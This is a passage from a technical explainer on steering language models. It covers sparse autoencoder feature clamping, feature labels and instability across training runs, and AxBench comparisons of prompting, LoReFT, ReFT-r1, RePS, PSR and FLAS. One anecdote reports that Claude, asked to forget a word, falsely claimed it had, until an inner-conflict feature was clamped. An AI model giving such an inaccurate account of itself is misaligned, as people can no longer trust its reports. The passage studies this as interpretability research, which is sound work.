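Difference-in-means needs a new set of contrasting texts for every concept, and ReFT needs examples of the desired output. For feature steering, researchers instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) once on a model's hidden states, without labels. This gives them a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions to choose from.

### A dictionary trained without labels

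An SAE is a network with two layers. The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of numbers, one per feature, and the decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

$$z_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $w_i$ is the vector that detects the feature, and $d_i$ is the direction that the feature writes. The constants $b_i$ and $c$ also come from training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an activity is never negative. The difference $h - \hat h$ is the reconstruction error.

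Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train their SAEs to minimize

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(h)\,\lVert d_i \rVert,$$

averaged over many hidden states. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activities to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ closes a loophole, because the network could otherwise halve an activity and double the direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged at half the penalty. From here on, every $d_i$ has length 1. Newer SAEs often enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activities, and JumpReLU SAEs set an activity to zero unless it passes a trained threshold.

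The design relies on superposition, since breaking a hidden state into a sparse sum makes sense only if few concepts are active at once. Templeton and colleagues concede that they have no correct answer to check the result against, and that their training loss is only a proxy for how interpretable the features are to people.

Three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states.

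### How features get their labels

Training identifies a feature only by its position in a list. To describe what it represents, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. They can test this description by having a model use it to predict the feature's activity on new text. In such a test by Templeton and colleagues, 100 randomly chosen features were considerably easier to explain than 100 randomly chosen neurons.

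One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. It was also the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text.

These observations concern the texts that activate the feature. To test whether the feature also affects what the model writes, Templeton and colleagues clamped it.

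### Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge

Clamping a feature means holding its activity at a chosen value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activity, Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic reports that Claude's responses focus on the bridge as the feature's strength increases.

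Another feature was active on many kinds of programming error, in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model print an error message for correct code. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum, on code with a real bug, made the model print the result that the corrected code would have given. A third feature was active on functions that add numbers. Clamping it high made the model write that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3, and that the function computes a sum.

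The examples are striking, but Templeton and colleagues selected them to show that features have the effects their labels suggest. They did not rigorously compare features with other steering methods.

### Why clamping is a form of activation addition

To clamp a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen compute the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$, replace the feature's activity $z_f(h)$ with a value $\alpha$, decode the edited list of activities, and add the error back.

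Only one term of the decoder's sum changes, so the decoder now returns $\hat h + (\alpha - z_f(h))\,d_f$. Adding the error gives

$$\hat h + (\alpha - z_f(h))\,d_f + (h - \hat h) = h + (\alpha - z_f(h))\,d_f.$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so neither the other features nor the quality of the reconstruction affects the result. Feature steering is therefore activation addition along a dictionary direction, with a strength that depends on the input.

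For example, in a model whose hidden states have two coordinates, a researcher might clamp a feature with direction $d_f = (0.6, 0.8)$ to $\alpha = 10$.

| State $h$ | Activity $z_f(h)$ | Strength $\alpha - z_f(h)$ | State after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 3)$ | 4 | 6 | $(8.6, 7.8)$ |
| $(2.5, 0.1)$ | 0 | 10 | $(8.5, 8.1)$ |

Computing the reconstruction and the error explicitly gives the same result. Suppose that in the first state one other feature is active, with direction $(1,0)$ and activity 2, and that $c$ is zero. The reconstruction is $4 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 2 \times (1, 0) = (4.4, 3.2)$ and the error is $(0.6, -0.2)$. Raising the first activity from 4 to 10 changes the reconstruction to $(8, 8)$, and adding the error gives $(8.6, 7.8)$.

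Clamping a feature to a high value adds nearly the same amount of it whatever the text. If the feature is clamped to ten times its maximum, the edit adds between nine and ten times that maximum, as long as the feature's activity stays within its usual range. The Golden Gate demonstration was therefore very close to adding a fixed steering vector.

The edit's dependence on the input matters most when $\alpha$ is zero, which switches the feature off. The edit then subtracts 4 units of $d_f$ from the first state and leaves the second unchanged. RepE's projection would also change the second state, because $(2.5, 0.1)$ has a component of 1.58 along $d_f$ even though the feature is inactive there.

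Clamping is also closely related to ReFT. Wherever the feature is active, $z_f(h)$ equals $w_f \cdot h + b_f$, and the edit becomes

$$h + (\alpha - b_f - w_f \cdot h)\,d_f.$$

Where the feature is active, this is a rank-one LoReFT edit with $R = d_f^\top$, $W = d_f^\top - w_f^\top$ and constant $\alpha - b_f$. Where the feature is inactive, the edit adds the fixed vector $\alpha d_f$. The encoder's ReLU switches between these two cases, which a single LoReFT edit can't do.

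Not every study of SAE steering uses this procedure. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, add to the feature's activity and pass the decoder's output on without the error. Their edit is

$$h + s\,a_{\max}\, d_f - e,$$

where $s$ is the steering strength and $a_{\max}$ the largest activity of any feature on the prompt. Even at $s = 0$ the model loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If 35% of the variance is missing, the error is typically about 0.59 times as long as the state's deviation from its average, which is a large edit in its own right. Some of the incoherence that researchers observe under SAE steering may come from this and not from the feature.

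### A different source of directions

Since the edits are so similar, feature steering differs from the other methods mainly in how researchers obtain the direction.

| Method | Source of the direction | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Texts with and without the concept | The same for every state |
| LoReFT, rank one | Gradients from desired outputs | A linear function of the state |
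| Clamping | A dictionary trained without labels | $\alpha - z_f(h)$ |

A dictionary also supplies many labelled directions. Clamping several features adds their edits together, giving $h + \sum_f (\alpha_f - z_f(h))\,d_f$, so a developer can strengthen one concept and weaken two others without collecting examples. The directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the effects may overlap. Arad and colleagues tested only single features and regard interactions between features as an open problem.

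Templeton and colleagues make two arguments for the dictionary. It only has to be trained once, and finding a feature afterwards usually takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. It may also contain directions nobody would have thought to look for. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a transformer can't forget on request. A feature for inner conflict was active just before that answer. Clamping it to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and reply that it couldn't forget it. A researcher writing contrasting prompts would probably have started with honesty, and an honesty feature also worked in this case.

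Templeton and colleagues also made steering vectors by subtracting hidden states on the same few examples they had used to find their features. In most cases these vectors didn't steer the model as expected, even where the feature did. Using so few examples favors features, because Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to remove the noise in such vectors. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim an advantage for features only when examples are scarce.

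### A detector is not always a lever

Each feature has two vectors, $w_f$, which the encoder uses to detect the feature, and $d_f$, which clamping adds to the hidden state. The feature's label usually describes the texts that activate it, so the label depends on $w_f$, while the effect of steering depends on $d_f$ and how later layers process it. A label can therefore describe those texts accurately but be useless for predicting what steering will do. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls the general problem a discrepancy between prediction and control.

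Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. For each feature, they apply the model's usual rescaling, take the dot product of $d_f$ with every token's output vector, and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens. This technique, called the logit lens, treats the direction as if it lay in the last layer.

The *input score* is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, they raise the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model then ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they compute

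$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

with and without the intervention and subtract. The rank makes little difference. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, even rank 1,000 lowers the value by only 0.4%, so the score is essentially the rise in one token's probability.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength makes the model keep repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength produces a sentence about a girl with "her hair a mess", but at too high a strength the model writes only "hair".

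Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both often produced words that accompany the expected one. For instance, steering with a "contact" feature gave a text full of the word "lenses".

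They then steered the models on 50 short prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. Averaged over all features, the count was between 0.5 and 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random did not significantly improve it. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and added about 0.4 to the count. Layer alone doesn't explain the gain, since later-layer features averaged about 0.8 before filtering.

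This experiment is somewhat circular because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens. The filter also helped on AxBench, a shared benchmark on which a language model judges whole answers, and that is better evidence. The output score works better for concepts with obvious tokens, such as "hair". A feature for deception or for errors in code could change a model's behavior without favoring any particular word, and a low score would wrongly count against it.

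### Split and missing concepts

A larger SAE dictionary can add new features and also divide a smaller dictionary's features into narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to several narrower ones in the larger SAEs.

| Dictionary size | San Francisco features | Features inactive over 10 million tokens |
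|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | About 2% |
| 4 million | 2 | 35% |
| 34 million | 11 | 65% |

A developer who wants the model to talk about San Francisco has to decide whether to clamp one of the eleven features or all of them, and at what strengths. A difference-in-means vector computed from texts about the city avoids this choice.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem, feature absorption, which earlier researchers had found. If a dictionary has one feature for words starting with L and another for "lion", the general feature can stay inactive on "lion" because the specific one already covers it. Under the clamping formula, setting the general feature to zero changes nothing on a token where it is already inactive, so someone who tried to remove the concept this way would miss words like "lion".

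Some concepts have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features in their largest SAE for only about 60% of the boroughs. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training data. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model.

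A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. But a developer would then have to find the right combination, which makes a ready-made dictionary much less convenient.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Clamping adds the reconstruction error back, so a poor reconstruction doesn't damage the hidden state. But any trace of a concept in the error remains in the hidden state even when a researcher sets the concept's feature to zero.

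The sparsity penalty makes this worse by lowering every activity a little, which is called shrinkage. If a concept contributes 4 units along $d_f$ and the encoder returns 3.5, clamping to zero leaves half a unit behind. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms SAEs, and later designs such as JumpReLU are partly attempts to avoid it. Shrinkage matters little when adding a concept, because half a unit is a small error when the feature is clamped to ten times its maximum.

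### Labels that mislead

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models produced plausible labels for features of SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. Those transformers had learned nothing, so a plausible label is weak evidence that a feature matters to the model.

Labels can also be too broad or too narrow. Templeton and colleagues chose four features that were easy to interpret and confirmed that strong activity in each reliably indicated the labelled concept. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature becomes active every time its concept appears.

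Jørgensen and Hansen argue that bad labels, more than bad features, explain why SAEs have steered poorly. They replaced the labels with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, had given their own posts. A feature matched the tag "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in most baseball posts and on few tokens elsewhere. They discarded rare tags and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features made the model bring up the labelled topic nearly as reliably as a written instruction did, while steering with features that had the usual machine-written labels was much less reliable.

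Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered features by output score, but leaving that filter out made only a modest difference. Well-chosen features that detect a topic were thus mostly good at steering towards it too, which seems to conflict with the split that Arad and colleagues found between detecting and steering. The two results may be compatible, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested no early layers. Because of their selection, the result shows only that a dictionary contains features that steer well towards common topics. A developer with a particular topic in mind may not find one among the best matches.

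### Two training runs, two dictionaries

SAEs trained from different random starting values learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, but from different starting values. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

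The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had good labels. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in another dictionary was quite different. Dictionaries were more alike when trained for longer and less alike when they had more features. SAEs with the older ReLU design were also more alike than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the hidden states, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features.

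Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial defense. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often a feature from one run had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of runs. Most features reappeared nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also tended to track superficial patterns. Their labels mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

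The 75% and 30% figures are compatible because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model, a smaller dictionary and a looser criterion that compared only the decoder vectors.

They also found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. If a concept takes up a plane, for example, two runs may split it along different pairs of axes. But the shared subspace has an effective size of roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so it leaves much undetermined.

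All this matters less for steering than for explaining a model. A developer can test a direction by adding it and reading the output, and a direction that works is still usable even if another training run fails to find it. But a feature's number and label are valid only for one dictionary, so a team that retrains its SAE has to find and test its steering features again.

### Transcoders and other dictionaries

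Several groups are trying to make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed hidden states almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Other groups tie the directions to typical data points, arrange the features in a fixed order of importance, or train on text the model has written.

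An SAE reconstructs the hidden state it receives, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse list of features. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation and not just the result. Clamping works almost the same way as with an SAE, by adding $(\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$ to the MLP's output, with $z_f$ computed from the MLP's input. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues wanted to use transcoders but saw a serious obstacle. They suspected that models spread a single feature over several layers, so a transcoder for one MLP would capture only part of it.

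Bhalla and colleagues turned the logit lens into a steering method in which each direction is already labeled with a token. They treat each token's score as a feature, raise the score for a token such as "Paris", and convert the scores back into a hidden state with an approximate inverse of the output matrix. This again adds a fixed direction at a strength that depends on the input.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the method with SAEs, probes and steering vectors on four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, using 210 open-ended prompts. The lens methods generally did best on simple, concrete topics, and the researchers suspect that labelling errors worsened the SAEs' results. Their SAE edits also left out the reconstruction error, which further disadvantaged SAEs relative to steering vectors. A vocabulary has no single token for inner conflict or faulty code, so a developer still needs an SAE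 or a set of examples for concepts like these.

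## Which method steers best on the same test?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark than that of Bhalla and colleagues, and it scores prompting, fine-tuning and edits to hidden states on one scale. Researchers have since used it to argue both for and against SAEs and to compare many newer methods.

### How AxBench works

The benchmark uses the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers steered the smaller model at layers 10 and 20 and the larger one at layers 20 and 31. For each of the four sites, they sampled 500 concepts from the machine-written labels of Gemma Scope's SAE features. One of these labels is "error messages related to system calls and file operations".

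Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote half of them by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers. The other half are the Gemma model's answers to a fixed set of instructions, which all concepts share. The data for one concept cost less than a cent.

In the detection task, a method uses the hidden states to identify which texts contain the concept. The test includes hard cases in which a related word has a different meaning. If the concept is river banks, for example, a text might mention a bank that lends money. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

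In the steering task, the model answers requests from AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions, while the method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The total is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

Two answers from Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments show the effect. They steered Gemma 2 9B towards alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening". The model answered correctly, then advised the user to drink responsibly. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its total was $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. When they steered it towards China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but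 0 for relevance, so its total was 0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1.

Low averages on this benchmark mostly reflect how often a method scores zero. The lowest total above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three of its ratings are 1, so a method that averages 0.178 must have scored zero on at least 82% of its answers.

Each concept comes with ten instructions. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 values, chose the best one for each concept using five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. Prompting got no such tuning, but it was still a serious baseline, because GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept that told the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place, and sometimes gave examples.

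### ReFT-r1, a direction that detects and steers

Along with the benchmark, Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one unit vector $w$ for both tasks. The detection score of token $i$ is

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w).$$

During training, the method also adds $w$ to every hidden state, at a strength equal to the average of the $k$ highest detection scores in the text:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w.$$

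If four tokens have scores of 0, 1, 5 and 3 and $k$ is 2, the edit adds $4w$ to each of them. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log p_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} a_i$$

on the examples that contain the concept. The first term rewards a vector that makes those texts more likely. Since the strength comes from the detection scores, $w$ can only help if it also responds to the concept. The second term discourages it from responding to every token, and in the example it penalizes a total of $0 + 1 = 1$.

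After training, ReFT-r1 adds $\alpha w$ with a fixed strength, as activation addition does. Although it shares part of its name and training with LoReFT, it doesn't adapt the edit to the state as LoReFT does.

The researchers trained a ReFT-r1 direction for each of about 16,000 concepts, then trained a network to predict the direction from the concept's description. For concepts the network hadn't seen, the predicted directions scored 0.415 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.466 at layer 20 of the 9B model, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for directions trained in the normal way. A linear map with a constant could translate directions from one model to the other. Translated directions scored 0.444 on the 2B model and 0.541 on the 9B model. Much of a direction's usefulness for steering therefore carries over between these two models.

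### The results

The table gives averages over all four sites, and separate steering scores for layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Detection, average | Steering, average | Steering, 2B, layer 20 | Steering, 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 (2B only) | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
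| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE, feature with the label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| SAE, feature chosen on examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.132 | 0.186 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.108 |

Wu, Arora and colleagues conclude that prompting steers best, followed by fine-tuning, with representation steering far behind. This partly depends on how they sort the methods. They class LoReFT as fine-tuning and ReFT-r1 as representation steering, although both leave the model's weights alone and edit its hidden states. If LoReFT counts as an edit to hidden states, then such an edit beats LoRA at all four sites and full fine-tuning at both sites on the 2B model. (The researchers could afford full fine-tuning for only 20 concepts, so that comparison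 is rough.)

Prompting's lead comes almost entirely from the larger model. On the 2B model, prompting and LoReFT both average about 0.71. On the 9B model, prompting rises to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77. Jørgensen and Hansen say the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters if the aim is to understand hidden states, but someone who wants a model to mention baseball has good reason to use that training.

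The low score for linear artificial tomography is weak evidence about RepE as a whole. The benchmark's version pairs hidden states at random and omits the template that Zou and colleagues found important for reading concepts. The benchmark also leaves out contrast vectors and LoRRA, which did best in Zou and colleagues' control experiments.

Each concept was the label of a feature in the SAE's dictionary, so the SAE had a feature for every concept, at least in name. Difference-in-means, computed from 144 examples, still beat that feature on 58.7% of the concepts, with ties counted as half. The researchers added the feature's direction straight to the hidden state, so reconstruction errors can't have caused the poor result. They attribute it at least partly to the labels.

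They also tried clamping, which scored even lower, at 0.088 on average. This is surprising, because clamping a feature to a high value is nearly the same as adding its direction. The cause may be their formula, which, as printed, subtracts the encoder's raw dot product instead of the feature's activity after the threshold. The edit would then move the state by an uncontrolled amount even where the feature is inactive. That would fit their observation that low clamping values affected the model much as high ones did. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped features and got far better scores, so clamping itself is probably not the cause.

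### Why good detectors can steer badly

Linear probes show the largest gap between detection and steering of any method in the table. They tie with the best detectors but score 0.098 on steering, below almost every other method. A detector can tell texts apart using just the parts of the hidden state that vary least for other reasons, while a steering vector has to reproduce the change that the concept makes, including the parts that are hard to detect.

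Suppose a concept adds $(1,1)$ to the hidden state, and unrelated content makes the first coordinate vary with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 9. If these variations are independent and normally distributed, the best linear detector divides each coordinate of the shift by that coordinate's variance, which gives $(1, 1/9)$. Because this detector mostly ignores the second coordinate, adding it to the hidden state pushes in a direction 39 degrees away from the concept's actual effect. The difference-in-means recovers $(1,1)$, which may be one reason it steers better than the probe.

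The SAE scores also show that better detection did not improve steering. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the feature that detected each concept best, instead of using the feature with the matching label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly. The SAE therefore often contained a much better detector than the feature with the matching label.

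A method can also score high on detection without capturing the concept in any depth. A simple classifier that counts words in the text, with no access to the model, reached 0.914. The researchers note that it relies on regularities in machine-written text.

Those regularities may have hurt difference-in-means at steering. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without it, often in response to different kinds of request. The difference between the averages of the two sets must therefore include the difference between the two models' writing styles. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of prompts that differed in a single letter. ReFT-r1 learns from the same examples as difference-in-means, but it is trained to find directions that change the output in the right way. It detects concepts almost exactly as well as difference-in-means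 and steers more than twice as well.

### Did the benchmark underrate SAEs?

Jørgensen and Hansen present their study as a partial rebuttal on behalf of SAEs. On several Stack Exchange forums, the features they matched to users' tags scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench (roughly 0.6) and far higher than SAEs did there, but still lower than prompting.

Their procedure differs from the original in several ways at once, and three of them could account for the gain.

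Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Wu, Arora and colleagues write that they also chose it separately for every concept in AxBench, though Jørgensen and Hansen believed AxBench had used one value throughout. Jørgensen and Hansen did search more thoroughly, trying 20 strengths and 20 instructions. But when they ran 100 random features with their original labels, the scores were close to the old SAE result, so better tuning explains little of the difference.

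Part of the gain comes from easier concepts and not from SAEs. A tag like "baseball" is a simpler target than many machine-written labels, and prompting also scored clearly higher on the new concepts. But easier concepts can't explain all of the gain, because steering with features improved more than prompting did on the concept rating.

Jørgensen and Hansen compared their chosen features with random ones, keeping the original machine-written labels for both. The chosen features steered better, even when the selection hadn't used output scores. So the selection found features that were better for steering, not just better labels for them.

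The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's 500 sampled concepts, and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. If simpler concepts helped prompting, they would probably have helped LoRA too. The procedure also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with another group's SAEs, so it may not transfer easily between models.

It remains unclear whether features that are easier to interpret also steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, which found some correlation, most clearly in JumpReLU SAEs that activate few features at a time. AxBench's SAEs activate more features per token, so they may have been the wrong ones to test. But when Jørgensen and Hansen tried both kinds, the number of active features made little difference. They did find that features that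 matched a human label well also steered well, which supports the link. However, the SAE features that AxBench chose for detection did not steer well, so a good match with a concept helps but doesn't guarantee good steering.

### A better way to train a vector

AxBench included a steering vector trained directly on the desired outputs, which scored 0.001 on the 2B model and 0.024 on the 9B model, both at layer 20. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained a vector with the same kind of loss and got 0.568 and 0.788. They mainly searched more carefully for settings and varied the vector's strength at random during training. The original scores were near zero because the training had failed, not because fixed vectors can't score higher.

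Their main contribution is a new training objective, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). For each instruction $x$, it uses an answer $y^c$ that contains the concept and an ordinary answer $y$. Let $p_+$ be the model's probabilities with the vector added. RePS computes

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_+(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_+(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model finds the steered answer unlikely. A second quantity, $\Delta^-$, swaps the roles of the answers. For this one the researchers remove the vector's direction from the hidden states, and the ordinary answer should win. Training minimizes

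$$-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The vector therefore has to bring the concept in when added and take it out when removed.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also applied RePS to LoRA and LoReFT, each at rank 4 on four layers, and extended the test to two Gemma 3 models.

| Steering score | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
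|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, ordinary loss | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

On the 2B model, LoRA and LoReFT beat both the single vector and prompting. On the three larger models, the vector beats LoRA and LoReFT, even though they are more flexible edits, and prompting beats everything. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a longer search for settings might help LoRA and LoReFT, and LoReFT's collapse at 27B looks more like failed training than a property of the method.

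The Gemma 3 columns aren't comparable with the other two because they cover 100 concepts instead of 500, use improved training data and allow answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. So the table doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer. Within the Gemma 3 columns, RePS raises the vector's score by at most 0.04, which suggests its advantage over a well-tuned ordinary loss shrinks on larger models.

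When used to suppress concepts, RePS vectors were generally harder for users to get around than written instructions.

Bao and colleagues confirm that the training objective matters a great deal for steering vectors, but disagree about the effect of model size. In their experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, prompting stopped improving at Gemma 2 9B, while trained vectors kept improving.

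### Methods that learn from prompting, and methods that beat it

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a kind of activation steering. An instruction at the start of a prompt changes the hidden states of later tokens. One can measure the change by running the same answer with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of hidden states from the other. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the change is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

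Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), estimates the right amount from the state itself:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\, z.$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $w$ and $b$ set how strongly it is applied at each token. If $w \cdot h + b$ is $-2$ at one token and 3 at another, the edit does not change the first and adds $3\alpha z$ to the second. Training makes the edited states resemble the states that the written instruction produces. The strongest version, A-PSR, does this at every layer.

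Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, depart further from a single direction. Their method, FLAS, trains one network on about 16,000 concepts at once. The network reads a concept's description $c$ and moves the hidden state in $N$ steps,

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v(h_k, t_k, c),$$

where $t_k = kT/N$ marks how far along the path the state is. If $v$ depended only on the concept, the steps would add up to $T\,v(c)$, an ordinary steering vector with strength $T$. Because $v$ also depends on the current state, the path can bend and differ from token to token.

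| Steering score on the layer-20 concepts | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fixed vector at one layer, trained to imitate prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Fixed vectors at all layers, trained to imitate prompting | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The fixed vectors in the third row nearly match prompting on the 9B model and beat it on the 2B model. Letting the strength vary by token adds another 0.07 to 0.09. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an adapter that shifts hidden states steered the 2B model about as well as a rank-8 LoRA. Much of the gap that AxBench found in 2025 therefore came from how researchers obtained their vectors and where they applied them.

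FLAS has the highest scores, but its network has 97.6 million trainable parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model, compared with a few thousand for a steering vector for one layer. It also needed a large training set, overtaking prompting only once the set contained somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. Once trained, it can steer toward a new concept without more training or a separate strength setting. On concepts it hadn't seen, it scored 1.015 on the 2B model, against 0.762 for prompting. On the 9B model, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. That difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, given that the 95% confidence interval for the 2B score extends about 0.05 either way.

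On unseen concepts, the 2B score fell to 0.837 with a single step instead of several, still higher than prompting's score. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the large network and its training data, and the rest from the curved path.

A-PSR scores higher than prompting on the harmonic mean because its answers mention the concept more strongly. On the 2B model, its answers were also noticeably less relevant to the request than prompted ones, a trade-off that a developer might not accept.

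### What AxBench doesn't measure

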